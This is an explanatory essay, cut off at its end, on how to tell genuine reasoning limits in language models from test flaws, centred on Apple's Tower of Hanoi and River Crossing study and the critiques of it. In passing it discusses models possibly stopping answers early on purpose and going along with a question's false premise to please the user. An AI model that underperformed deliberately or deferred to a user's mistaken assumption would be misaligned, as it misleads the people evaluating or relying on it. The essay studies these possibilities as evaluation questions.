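# Telling a real reasoning limit in AI models from a flaw in the test

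## How a failed test becomes a claim about reasoning

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what should follow. Since 2024 AI companies have also released reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers test both on benchmarks, which are collections of problems with a fixed scoring rule. In many published results, accuracy is high on small problems, drops as the problems grow, and ends near zero. Researchers usually conclude that the models cannot reason past that size, and critics usually reply that something about the test caused the low scores.

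A reasoning limit, in the strict sense, is a level or kind of difficulty at which a model fails because it cannot do the reasoning. An artifact is a failure or success caused by the test rather than by the ability under study. If a model has reached a reasoning limit, more room to answer or a better grader will not help. If the failure is an artifact, it may disappear when someone repeats the experiment with one detail changed. Researchers tell the two apart with controls, which are versions of the experiment that each remove one possible cause of the result to see whether the result stays.

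### From a score to a limit

The inference runs: the model scored near zero on problems of this size, therefore it cannot reason about problems of this size. As a first guess that is reasonable. As a conclusion it leans on at least five other premises:

- The problem has a solution. A zero on an impossible problem carries no information about the solver.
- The answer fits. Every model has an output budget, the largest number of tokens it may write in one reply, thinking included.
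- The grader is right. It accepts every correct answer, even one in an unexpected layout, and rejects the wrong ones.
- The instruction is clear, so that the model attempts the task the researcher had in mind.
- The failure repeats when the researcher runs the same problem again or words it differently.

Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Tokens can cause failures of their own. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, gives the example of "strawberry", which a model may receive as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry". A model that miscounts the letters never had direct access to them, so the mistake is more like a failure of perception than of reasoning.

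If one of these premises is false, the zero may be an artifact of the test. The score alone can't settle this, because a model scores zero both when the problem is impossible and when it can't do the reasoning. Good scores depend on similar premises. A model can succeed without reasoning if the grader is lenient or a solution appears in the training data.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long dealt with this problem, because infants and animals cannot explain why they failed a test either. Their main tool is the distinction, introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky in the 1960s, between competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, and performance, what it does with that capacity on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped, whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in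 Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Both examples come from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), which applies the distinction to machines.

The distinction is useful because it suggests experiments. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they do not know unsupported objects fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists tested infants without requiring them to use their hands. They showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers does not learn to speak, but its vocal tract is unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never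 acquired the grammar. Because his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was stronger evidence of a real limit on his ability to learn language.

Firestone calls such comparisons "species-fair" and asks for the same care in testing machines. Image classifiers, for instance, had confidently labelled certain abstract noise patterns as a "crossword puzzle", which looked like proof that they don't see the way people do. But a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

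Firestone's last case suggests that the distinction cannot be used to excuse every failure. Nine image networks, trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, stayed at or near chance. Firestone finds few superficial explanations for this. The images were plain, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and ducklings and insects manage comparable tasks. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. A cleverer test might still reveal the ability, but Firestone accepts the difference as a deep one for networks of that design.

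*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the hasty assumption that a language model's failure always shows a missing competence. It defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. A model with that capacity can still score badly for several reasons. A grammar test may ask it which of two sentences is better English, which adds the task of making an explicit judgement. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences avoids that task and often gives better results. A low limit on thinking can also lower the score, much as a student may fail to solve a problem in her head but manage it with pen and paper.

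The phrase "ideal conditions" weakens this definition because a defender of the model can always ask for better ones. *Deflating Deflationism* offers a usable rule, which counts a failure against a capacity unless there is a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the capacity's absence. A critic of the test therefore also has to show that a flaw in it accounts for the failures, since it is easy to point to something that could have gone wrong.

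Chomsky treats the limits of working memory as separate from a speaker's knowledge of grammar, though they can interfere with its use. In a puzzle that takes hundreds of moves, keeping track of the position might also be separate from the ability being tested, or it might be that ability. No definition settles this, so the researcher has to state which it is. Much of the disagreement over the Apple study comes from readers who answered that question differently.

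*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy overstated the ability of OpenAI's o3 when puzzles came as text and understated it when the same puzzles came as images. The experiment used ConceptARC, a set of 480 small grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Models had to state the rule as well as draw the grid. On the text version, o3 got 77% right on its medium setting, against 73% for people. With access to Python, its accuracy was about the same, but roughly 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, against about 7% for people. Models sometimes relied on the arbitrary numbers that encode the colours. On the image version, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but drew the right grid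 for only 29%. Sorting the rules took human judgement, and about a fifth of the human rules behind correct grids were unusable, so the gap between people and models is approximate.

### The Apple study and its four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), brought these questions to a wide public in June 2025. The researchers wanted a test that did not rely on mathematics contests, because the models may have seen those problems in training. They had some reason to suspect this, since people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American contest, than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse. A researcher can also make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. An instance is one concrete puzzle of a given type and size, such as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

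Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks on the first peg, in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. The player moves the top disk of one stack at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 must be moved to the spare peg, and afterwards they must be moved back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

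Checker Jumping is played on a single row with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour to land there, but it may never move backward. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 with four checkers of each colour, so the number of moves grows quadratically with *n*.

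In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two or three people and cannot travel empty. On either bank or in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With three pairs and a two-seat boat, the solution takes 11 crossings, and the number of crossings grows roughly linearly with the number of pairs.

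Blocks World begins with lettered blocks in stacks, which the player must rearrange to match a given arrangement. The player may move only the top block of a stack, either onto another stack or to an empty place. In Apple's version, the blocks start in two stacks and must end up interleaved in one. The length of the solution also grows about linearly with the number of blocks.

The researchers mainly compared models with and without thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run either way, while the Chinese company DeepSeek offers R1, a reasoning model, and V3, an ordinary model on the same base. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, which does not expose its chain of thought, and a smaller model derived from R1, but only for accuracy. All of these models date from about early 2025, and the problem size at which one of them fails is weak evidence of where a later model would fail.

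Claude and the DeepSeek models had an output budget of 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 samples for each model at each size because a model's replies to the same prompt vary. At every step, the model gives each possible next token a raw score *z*, and the program draws one token at random with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. The main experiments used a temperature of 1.0, at which the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely, and at zero the program always takes the top one. A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator behind the draws, so a new seed usually produces a different reply. Twenty-five samples are enough to show a collapse but can't prove that the true success rate is zero, because a model with a true success rate of 11% would still fail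 all 25 about one time in twenty.

Shojaee and colleagues wrote a simulator for each puzzle to grade the solutions. It ran the moves in order, checked each against the rules, recorded where the first illegal move occurred, and compared the final position with the goal. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it a failure. The researchers also discarded replies that were not in the requested format, so that formatting errors would not count as reasoning errors.

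### What the scores showed

The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small instances, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized instances, and both kinds failed on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues describe these as three regimes of difficulty. They also note that the two kinds of model had performed about equally well on MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, when allowed the same number of tokens.

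The study drew attention mainly because accuracy collapsed to near zero once puzzles passed a certain size. This happened to every reasoning model tested, though not at the same size. On Tower of Hanoi, the trouble started at seven or eight disks. R1 still solved 18.2% of its eight-disk samples but none with nine. (That percentage isn't possible with 25 samples, so the number must have been different, perhaps because of the format filter.) The number of moves in a correct solution does not explain the pattern across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was close to perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, making an illegal move as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, the point of collapse partly depends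 on how familiar the puzzle is, which makes it hard to compare difficulty between puzzles. The researchers prefer to follow a model within one puzzle.

As instances grew, the reasoning models wrote more thinking tokens, up to a size close to the point of collapse. Beyond that size, they oddly wrote fewer, even though most replies were far below the token budget. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a limit on how far thinking can scale with difficulty. But token counts alone don't establish the cause, since they would fall both if a model had no workable approach and if it cut a long list short.

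The paper suggests from these measurements that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Readers went further. The technology news site VentureBeat quoted the founder of an AI writing tool as saying that Apple had just proved that such models "don't actually reason at all". The simulators had measured only whether particular models could write out a complete and faultless list of moves for four puzzles, in one reply and without tools.

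Objections came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the reported failures on output limits, a rigid grader and some unsolvable River Crossing instances. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated parts of the work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed on Tower of Hanoi from around eight disks, but it solved most of the solvable River Crossing instances. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse on a relabelled Tower of Hanoi and attributes it to small random errors that add up. A November 2025 copy of Apple's revised paper leaves out the disputed River Crossing instances and Tower of Hanoi beyond twelve disks, and includes an appendix responding to criticism.

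## Checking that the problem can be solved and the grader is right

The first control is to check, before running any model, that every problem has a solution and that the grader would accept it. Apple's River Crossing test failed this check. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs of actors and agents and a three-seat boat for more pairs. With three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so every model was bound to score zero on those instances.

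### Which River Crossing puzzles have a solution

With *N* pairs and *k* seats, the puzzle has a solution if *k* is at least 4, or if *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Two seats are therefore enough for three pairs, and three seats for five. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the rule in this form, but it wrongly counts one pair with a one-seat boat as solvable. Whoever rows across has to row back, so the pair can never both cross. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022), in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, list a boat size of at least two as a separate condition.

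*River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) gives the same rule in terms of the smallest boat that works: two seats for up to three pairs, three for four or five pairs, and four for six or more. It uses the jealous husbands puzzle, in which no wife may be with other men unless her own husband is there. This is the same as Apple's puzzle, with wives instead of actors and husbands instead of agents.

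The rule follows in a few steps. Suppose that, between two crossings, there are agents on both banks. Any actor without their own agent would then be with someone else's, which isn't allowed. So whenever the agents are split between the banks, each bank holds only complete actor-agent pairs.

With six pairs and a three-seat boat, all the agents start on the left and at most three can cross at once, so the first split leaves at most three pairs on the right. Then the boat has to go back. It can carry all the agents from the right bank, which puts every agent on the left again, or it can carry one complete pair, which leaves at most two pairs on the right and at least four on the left. The next crossing can take one pair over, which brings the right bank back to three at most. The alternative is to take every agent from the left bank at once, but there are at least four of them and only three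 seats, so the right bank never has more than three pairs.

With five pairs, only three agents are on the left after the pair has gone back, and they fit in the boat. The same steps give the formula for two and three seats. At most *k* pairs get across, one comes back, and the remaining *N* − (*k* − 1) agents must fit into *k* seats. A fourth seat removes the obstacle because the boat can take two pairs over and bring one back, so each round trip moves one more pair across.

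The case of three pairs and two seats matters most in the dispute, so it is worth seeing in full. This is Efimova's solution with Apple's names, where a1 is the first actor and A1 that actor's agent:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the right | a1, a2 | a3, A1, A2, A3 | a1, a2 |
| 2, to the left | a2 | a2, a3, A1, A2, A3 | a1 |
| 3, to the right | a2, a3 | A1, A2, A3 | a1, a2, a3 |
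| 4, to the left | a1 | a1, A1, A2, A3 | a2, a3 |
| 5, to the right | A2, A3 | a1, A1 | a2, a3, A2, A3 |
| 6, to the left | a3, A3 | a1, a3, A1, A3 | a2, A2 |
| 7, to the right | A1, A3 | a1, a3 | a2, A1, A2, A3 |
| 8, to the left | a2 | a1, a2, a3 | A1, A2, A3 |
| 9, to the right | a1, a3 | a2 | a1, a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 10, to the left | a1 | a1, a2 | a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 11, to the right | a1, a2 | nobody | everyone |

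At crossing 6, a complete pair returns to the starting bank. A solver that always prefers to keep people on the far bank will never get past this point.

### Checking by search

A tester who doesn't know the rule can use breadth-first search to find out whether an instance can be solved. The program records which bank each of the 2*N* people is on and where the boat is, which makes 2^(2*N*+1) possible states, or 128 for three pairs and 8,192 for six. It starts with everyone on the left and lists all the states that one legal crossing can reach, then all the new states that a second crossing can reach, and so on, without listing any state twice. If the search reaches the goal, the number of rounds is the length of the shortest solution. If a round adds no new states before the goal is reached, the instance is impossible. With six pairs and three seats there are at most 298 ways to fill the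 boat, so the search needs fewer than 2.5 million checks, which take seconds on a laptop.

Most of the 8,192 states for six pairs break the safety rule. With *N* pairs, if all the agents are on one bank, the actors can stand anywhere, which gives 2^*N* arrangements for each bank. If the agents are split, every actor must be with their agent, which gives another 2^*N* − 2. With both boat positions, that makes 380 legal states for six pairs.

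With 100 pairs, the puzzle has about 3 × 10⁶⁰ raw states, too many for any computer to list. But a solver only needs to track how many actors and how many agents are on each bank. Efimova proves that this reduced puzzle, the better-known missionaries and cannibals, has a solution exactly when the original does, and that each of its solutions can be converted into one with named people. For *N* pairs, the reduced puzzle has 6*N* + 2 legal states, or 602 when *N* is 100. Her proof also supports Lawsen, who objected to Apple's instances by citing the limit of five pairs for missionaries and cannibals "and its variants".

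*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) bases its River Crossing problems on Apple's and reports its own preliminary analysis, which found no solutions for more than three pairs with a two-seat boat or more than five pairs with a three-seat boat. With four seats, every size tested, up to ten pairs, had a solution. For other versions of the puzzle, a search may be the only way to tell whether a solution exists. Spahn and Zeilberger let the numbers of missionaries and cannibals differ and require the missionaries to outnumber the cannibals by a fixed margin. They find conditions under which particular strategies work, but leave part of the question open.

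A program that checks answers is no substitute for confirming that each puzzle can be solved. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, test models on nine kinds of puzzle and use programs that accept only fully valid solutions. Such a program keeps wrong answers from passing, but it can't detect an impossible puzzle, because it correctly rejects every answer to one.

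In some of these nine puzzles, raising the difficulty can also make the problem unsolvable. In Boolean satisfiability, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, and researchers make it harder by adding clauses. Large random formulas with three variables per clause almost never have a solution once they have more than about 4.3 clauses per variable. A tester working in that range has to build each formula around a known solution or accept "no solution" as an answer. Water-jug puzzles can also be unsolvable, since jugs of six and four litres can never measure out five. A Rubik's Cube is always solvable if the tester scrambles a solved cube with legal turns, because reversing those turns solves it.

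An abrupt drop in accuracy is evidence about the model only if the larger problems can be solved. Utsho and colleagues hypothesize that genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually as problems grow, while pattern matching would fail abruptly. But on River Crossing with three seats, even a perfect solver would score 100% at five pairs and zero at six, because the six-pair problem has no solution.

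### What remained of Apple's result

In the appendix to their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues explain that they dropped the instances with six or more pairs because these need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for evaluating planning. They don't say that the dropped instances were impossible. They argue that their finding still holds because the models mostly fail from three pairs on, and three pairs take only 11 crossings.

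The argument is sound, since impossible instances at six pairs can't explain a failure at three, but the solvable sizes support a smaller claim than the original. Only four remain, and the boat changes after the second, which leaves two sizes for each boat. We also learn little from a correct answer at the smallest size, because Apple's system prompt illustrates the answer format with a complete, correct solution for two actors and two agents. (The Tower of Hanoi prompt does the same for three disks.) That leaves three pairs as the only informative size for the two-seat boat, and one size can't show how accuracy changes as a problem grows.

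Apple's suggestion that the models had rarely seen puzzles of this size is also doubtful. Three couples and a boat for two is the classic form of the puzzle. Efimova traces it to a collection by Alcuin from about 800, and researchers have used it and its missionary version to illustrate AI methods since the early 1960s. The models may have failed to connect Apple's version, which has actors and agents, with the more usual one about husbands and wives.

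A transcript in the appendix shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking attempting the puzzle with two pairs. The model writes that the constraint is unclear, then restates it correctly. It rejects a legal position three times, for instance on the grounds that actor a2 is with agent A1 and without A2, although A2 is on the same bank. It then settles on a plan whose third crossing leaves a1 with A2 while A1 is on the other bank, and declares the plan correct. (Apple's annotation notes the error but puts it on the wrong bank.) The puzzle can be solved in five crossings, and the prompt included a correct solution. None of the artifacts considered so far accounts for this failure, which looks like a real inability to apply a stated rule consistently. But this is a single transcript that the researchers picked as an example, so it doesn't show how often the model made such mistakes or whether other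 models make them.

### The rerun with solvable instances

For their rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept Apple's prompts with small changes and used only instances that have a solution. The boats had two to four seats, the number of pairs ranged from 2 to 100, and they ran ten trials of each combination. The model had little trouble with a two-seat or four-seat boat, whatever the number of pairs, and it reliably solved 100 pairs with four seats. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate, since a model that succeeds 74% of the time would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

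The two-seat result bears directly on what remained of Apple's finding, because it includes the case of three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro coped with the problem on which the models Apple tested collapsed, so the collapse doesn't reflect a limit of reasoning models in general, though it may still reflect a limit of those particular models. Testing whether the small changes to the prompt mattered would require running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 on the new version, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only Gemini models. For comparison, they estimated the other models' success rates by eye from Apple's graphs.

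The result for 100 pairs sounds more impressive than it is. With four seats, one pair can act as ferrymen for all the others:

1. Pair 1 and pair 2 row across.
2. Pair 1 rows back.
3. Pair 1 and pair 3 row across, and so on until everyone is over.

This takes *N* − 1 crossings to the right and *N* − 2 back, or 2*N* − 3 in total, which is 197 for 100 pairs. Both banks and the boat always hold complete pairs, so no move breaks the safety rule. A solver that has found the pattern for six pairs has found it for any number of pairs, and only has to write out the same two moves with a new number each time. Doing this for 197 moves takes some care but hardly any planning.

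Gemini used the most tokens on four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, and five pairs had the lowest success rate of any combination, although the shortest solutions take only nine and eleven crossings. The argument for the solvability rule shows why five pairs are so hard. The solver has to get exactly three actors across with the boat back on the left, send their three agents after them, bring back one complete pair, and then send the last three agents together. Every other way of splitting the agents leads back to an earlier position. Four pairs give the solver slightly more room to vary the moves.

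Adding a fourth seat to the boat removed the impossible instances but also made the large ones easier. They can be solved by repeating a routine instead of searching, so Gemini's success with 100 pairs is no evidence that it could handle a bigger version of the five-pair problem. No boat size gives a series of River Crossing puzzles that keeps growing and stays hard, and both the critics' data and Apple's appendix support this.

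With three seats, the puzzle is impossible for more than five pairs, as a rule stated earlier in the rerun paper implies. Yet the paper's discussion describes these instances as having "a broader solution space", in which a model eventually finds a valid path more easily. The large instances that Gemini solved all had four seats. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues use this supposedly easier region to explain why difficulty peaks at five pairs, which they place on the boundary between two regimes. There is a boundary at that size, but it separates three-seat puzzles that can be solved from those that can't.

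### When the instruction and the grader disagree

Even when a problem can be solved, the score can be misleading if the grader's criteria don't match the instruction. If the grader is stricter than the instruction, it marks correct answers as failures. If it is more lenient, it still accepts every correct answer, but the model may work on a harder task than the one the researcher is scoring.

Lawsen found that the Blocks World prompt in the first version of Apple's paper asked for "the minimum sequence of moves", while the simulator accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. Finding a shortest solution can be much harder than finding any solution. For Blocks World in general, a program can find a nearly shortest solution in time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every arrangement. Lawsen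 argues that a model that followed the prompt would search for a proof of optimality that the simulator didn't check.

The mismatch is real, and Apple's revised prompt no longer contains the word "minimum", although the main text's description of the puzzle still does. It is less certain that the mismatch lowered any scores. NP-hardness concerns the worst arrangements, and Apple's instances all follow the same regular interleaving pattern, for which finding a shortest solution may well be easy. Lawsen reports no run in which only the wording changed. A simple control would give the same models the same blocks with and without the word "minimum" and compare accuracy and the number of thinking tokens.

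A Tower of Hanoi transcript in the appendix to Apple's paper suggests that wording can influence how much a model thinks. With two disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the three-move solution immediately, then went over it six more times. The researchers present this as "overthinking", but in three of the six repetitions the model was reacting to the prompt. Twice it paused over the description of the goal, which seemed to leave out a disk, and once over an instruction to find the "minimum sequence of moves", which isn't in the published prompt. The model's answer was right, so this didn't affect the accuracy figures, but the number of tokens it used on an easy puzzle depended partly on a prompt that may have been faulty.

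The grader also needs testing. Before Apple's program runs the simulator, it extracts a list of moves from the model's reply, removes comments and converts the moves to a uniform notation. An error in this extraction step would look like an error by the model. To check for such errors, a tester can take correct solutions from the search described above and feed them to the grader in several layouts to see whether it accepts them all. The tester can then change one move so that it breaks a rule and see whether the grader detects the error. For this test, the search should take the puzzle's rules from a source other than the simulator, because a search that reuses the simulator's code will also reuse its mistakes.

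### Broken items and the highest honest score

Many benchmarks have no simulator and instead compare the model's reply with a stored answer or, for programming tasks, run tests on the model's code. If the stored answer is wrong, or a test checks for something the task didn't specify, a correct solution counts as a failure, so a capable model fails the item just as it would fail an impossible puzzle.

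If a share *b* of the items is broken in this way, the highest score a model can honestly get is 1 − *b*. If a River Crossing benchmark used Apple's boats and tested each size from two to ten pairs equally often, five of the nine sizes would be impossible and a perfect solver would score 44%. Apple reported accuracy separately for each size, which made the flaw much easier to spot than it would have been in an average.

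No model can beat that limit on impossible puzzles, because the simulator accepts nothing. With stored answers it can. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the sound items and *m* the probability that it gives the expected wrong answer on a broken one. Its score is then

*S* = (1 − *b*)*a* + *b* *m*

and any score above 1 − *b* means that *m* is greater than zero. If 10% of the items are broken and a model scores 94%, it must have matched at least 40% of the wrong answers. One possible reason is that the benchmark and its answers were in the training data. But the model may also have made the same tempting mistake as the person who wrote the answer, and on a multiple-choice test it can hit the wrong option by chance. A score above the limit is therefore a reason to look for leaked answers and doesn't prove that there were any.

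As models improve, broken items account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are broken and a model fails all of them. If the model solves half of the sound items, about 10% of its failures come from broken ones. If it solves 98% of the sound items, the share is about 72%. The problems that the best models still fail may therefore mostly reflect errors in the benchmark rather than the models' limits.

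For the same reason, an efficient audit starts with the items that strong models fail. But checking only those items introduces a bias, because removing broken items from the failures can only raise the scores, while wrong answers that a faulty grader accepted still count as correct. For a fair estimate, an auditor also has to check a random sample of the items that the models passed, and then rescore every model on the corrected set.

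### Impossible problems on purpose

Testers can use problems they know are impossible to check whether a model recognises that no solution exists or produces a plausible-looking one anyway. Apple's instances with six or more pairs could have been used this way if the test had been designed for it. But the prompt's question, "How should they cross the river?", presupposed an answer, and the reply had to include a list of moves. A reply that correctly explained why the crossing was impossible would have received no credit, because it would have contained no solution to extract.

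Lawsen goes further and writes that models received zeros "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he gives no transcripts of such replies. The zeros can't confirm it either, because a model that recognized the puzzle was unsolvable would get the same score as one that made up an illegal crossing.

A proper test mixes impossible problems with solvable ones that closely resemble them. For example, five pairs can cross the river in a three-seat boat but six cannot, and the wording of the two problems differs by only one number. Without the solvable problems, a model could get full marks by calling everything impossible. The tester needs to compare how often the model says "no solution" when there is none with how often it says so when there is one. Only the difference between these rates is evidence that the model can tell impossible problems from solvable ones.

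The wording of the prompt determines what an unsolvable puzzle tests. If the prompt warns that some puzzles have no solution, the model only has to detect which ones. If the prompt asks how the group should cross, the model must also reject the question's assumption that a crossing is possible, and a failure may come from a habit of going along with the user. Running both versions lets the tester distinguish that habit from a failure to detect that the puzzle is unsolvable. A model might also have read that a three-seat boat is too small for six pairs, so the tester should ask for a reason as well, or use a puzzle whose answer the model can't have looked up. For a water-jug puzzle, the reason can be as short as "two jugs with even capacities can only measure even amounts."

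Such a test could also show whether models use fewer tokens on puzzles they judge unsolvable. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the drop in tokens on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles as a sign that the model implicitly makes this judgement. Every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution, so the judgement, if the model makes it, is mistaken. In River Crossing, a tester could compare the tokens a model uses for six pairs with three seats, which is impossible, with those for five pairs with three seats and six pairs with four, which are both solvable. Fewer tokens on the impossible instance alone would support their interpretation, especially if the model also said that there was no solution. If the model used just as many tokens on it and then gave an illegal plan, a low token count elsewhere would need a different explanation.

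## Making problems harder without running out of room to answer

Tower of Hanoi has a solution at every size, so a tester can keep adding disks without setting an impossible puzzle. But each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and eventually the full list no longer fits in the output budget, so even a perfect solver scores zero. Lawsen blamed this for much of Apple's Tower of Hanoi result, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can explain.

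### How many disks fit

Apple's prompt requires each move to be written as three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Lawsen checked this format with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and counted about ten tokens per move. The list for *N* disks therefore takes about 10(2^*N* − 1) tokens. The last column of the table shows how many tokens per move remain for thinking after subtracting the final list from the 64,000-token budget.

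| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, list written twice | Thinking tokens left per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 | 241 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 10,220 | 115 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 | 53 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 | 21 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 | 6 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 | none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 | none |

If the model writes the list of moves only once, the most disks that fit is 12 (Lawsen gives the limit as "12–13"). But Apple's prompt tells the model to include the complete list whenever it explores a solution in its thinking, and again in the final answer. A model that follows the prompt writes the list at least twice, so even 12 disks are too many.

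A model might also write down where all the disks are after each move. Suppose this takes 50 tokens a move, on top of the ten for the final list. Ten disks then need 61,380 tokens, which only just fits, and eleven need about twice as many. So depending on how the model works, the budget rules out everything from 11, 12 or 13 disks upwards. With eight disks, a model would run out of room only if it used more than 250 tokens on every move or wrote out the whole list more than 25 times.

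The first version of Lawsen's comment gave a limit of six or seven disks, based on the assumption that the model repeats the whole list so far at every step. For *M* moves, this takes 10(1 + 2 + … + *M*) = 5*M*(*M* + 1) tokens. That is 20,160 tokens for six disks and 81,280 for seven, so the budget would run out almost exactly where the models started to fail. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and that on large puzzles they go straight to the final list. Lawsen accepted the correction and moved the old calculation to an appendix.

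*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the old formula to estimate that 64,000 tokens are enough for seven or eight disks. The paper's own runs contradict the formula. No reply hit the 30,000-token limit on puzzles of up to eight disks, although by the paper's formula seven disks alone would need about 80,000.

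### Where the first mistake comes

The models that Apple tested began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the finished list fills 2% to 4% of the budget. They also went wrong early in the list, whereas a reply that only ran out of room would be correct up to the point where it broke off. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues put the first wrong move for eight disks at around move 40 of 255 in one place and around move 50 in another, but either is at most about 500 tokens into the list. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023.

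The ordinary models are further evidence against the budget explanation, because they collapsed too, even though they write no separate thinking and have nearly the whole budget available for the list. On puzzles too large for either kind of model, the ordinary ones occasionally got further into the list before their first mistake. Results on the other puzzles are also evidence against the budget explanation. For example, the models collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, where the answer takes 24 moves, or roughly 240 tokens.

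Shojaee and colleagues were right to drop the puzzles with more than 12 disks if a model writes the list of moves only once. A model that follows the prompt exactly writes it more than once, so it has room for only 11 disks. Lawsen was therefore right about the largest puzzles in the original paper, but removing them doesn't change the collapse at seven or eight disks.

In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues call this inconsistent, since a longer puzzle shouldn't make a model fail sooner. The result is stranger than they suggest, because the two puzzles also begin with the same moves. To move twelve disks to the third peg, the player first has to move the top eleven to the spare peg, which requires first moving the top ten to the third peg. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest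 solution for twelve disks are therefore the solution for ten. Likewise, the first 255 moves for ten disks are the solution for eight.

So the model failed at different points in the same sequence. With 25 samples per puzzle size, this could be chance. If it isn't, the cause must be how the model responds to a puzzle with more disks, rather than the moves themselves.

### Do the models stop early on purpose?

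The second version of Lawsen's comment concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, but argues that models cut their answers short because they predict that the full answer will be long. The evidence is a sentence from a model's reply that a Twitter user posted while trying to replicate Apple's result: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." On this view, the models can solve the puzzle, and Apple's grader marks a sensible abbreviation as a failure.

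This is weak evidence for such a general claim. Lawsen doesn't say which model wrote the sentence, how many disks the puzzle had or how often such replies occur. The sentence also doesn't show why the model stopped, because a model that had lost track of the disks could produce the same words.

A model that merely stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues describe the failures they plotted as incorrect moves, and stopping early doesn't produce an incorrect move at position 40. Still, they don't report how many of the failed lists contained no incorrect move. Their simulator recorded the type of each failure, so they could settle the question by publishing the counts.

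A weaker version of the idea fits the data better. A model might cut its thinking short when the answer will be long, and write the list without working through the moves. This would explain why the wrong moves come early and why the models use fewer thinking tokens on the largest puzzles. But the grader would not be penalising a correct abbreviation, because the list is wrong. It is still unclear whether the model could have got it right with more effort.

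Several experiments could test this:

- Sort the failed replies into those with an illegal move and those that are legal but unfinished. If early stopping causes the collapse, unfinished lists should make up most of the failures near the point of collapse.
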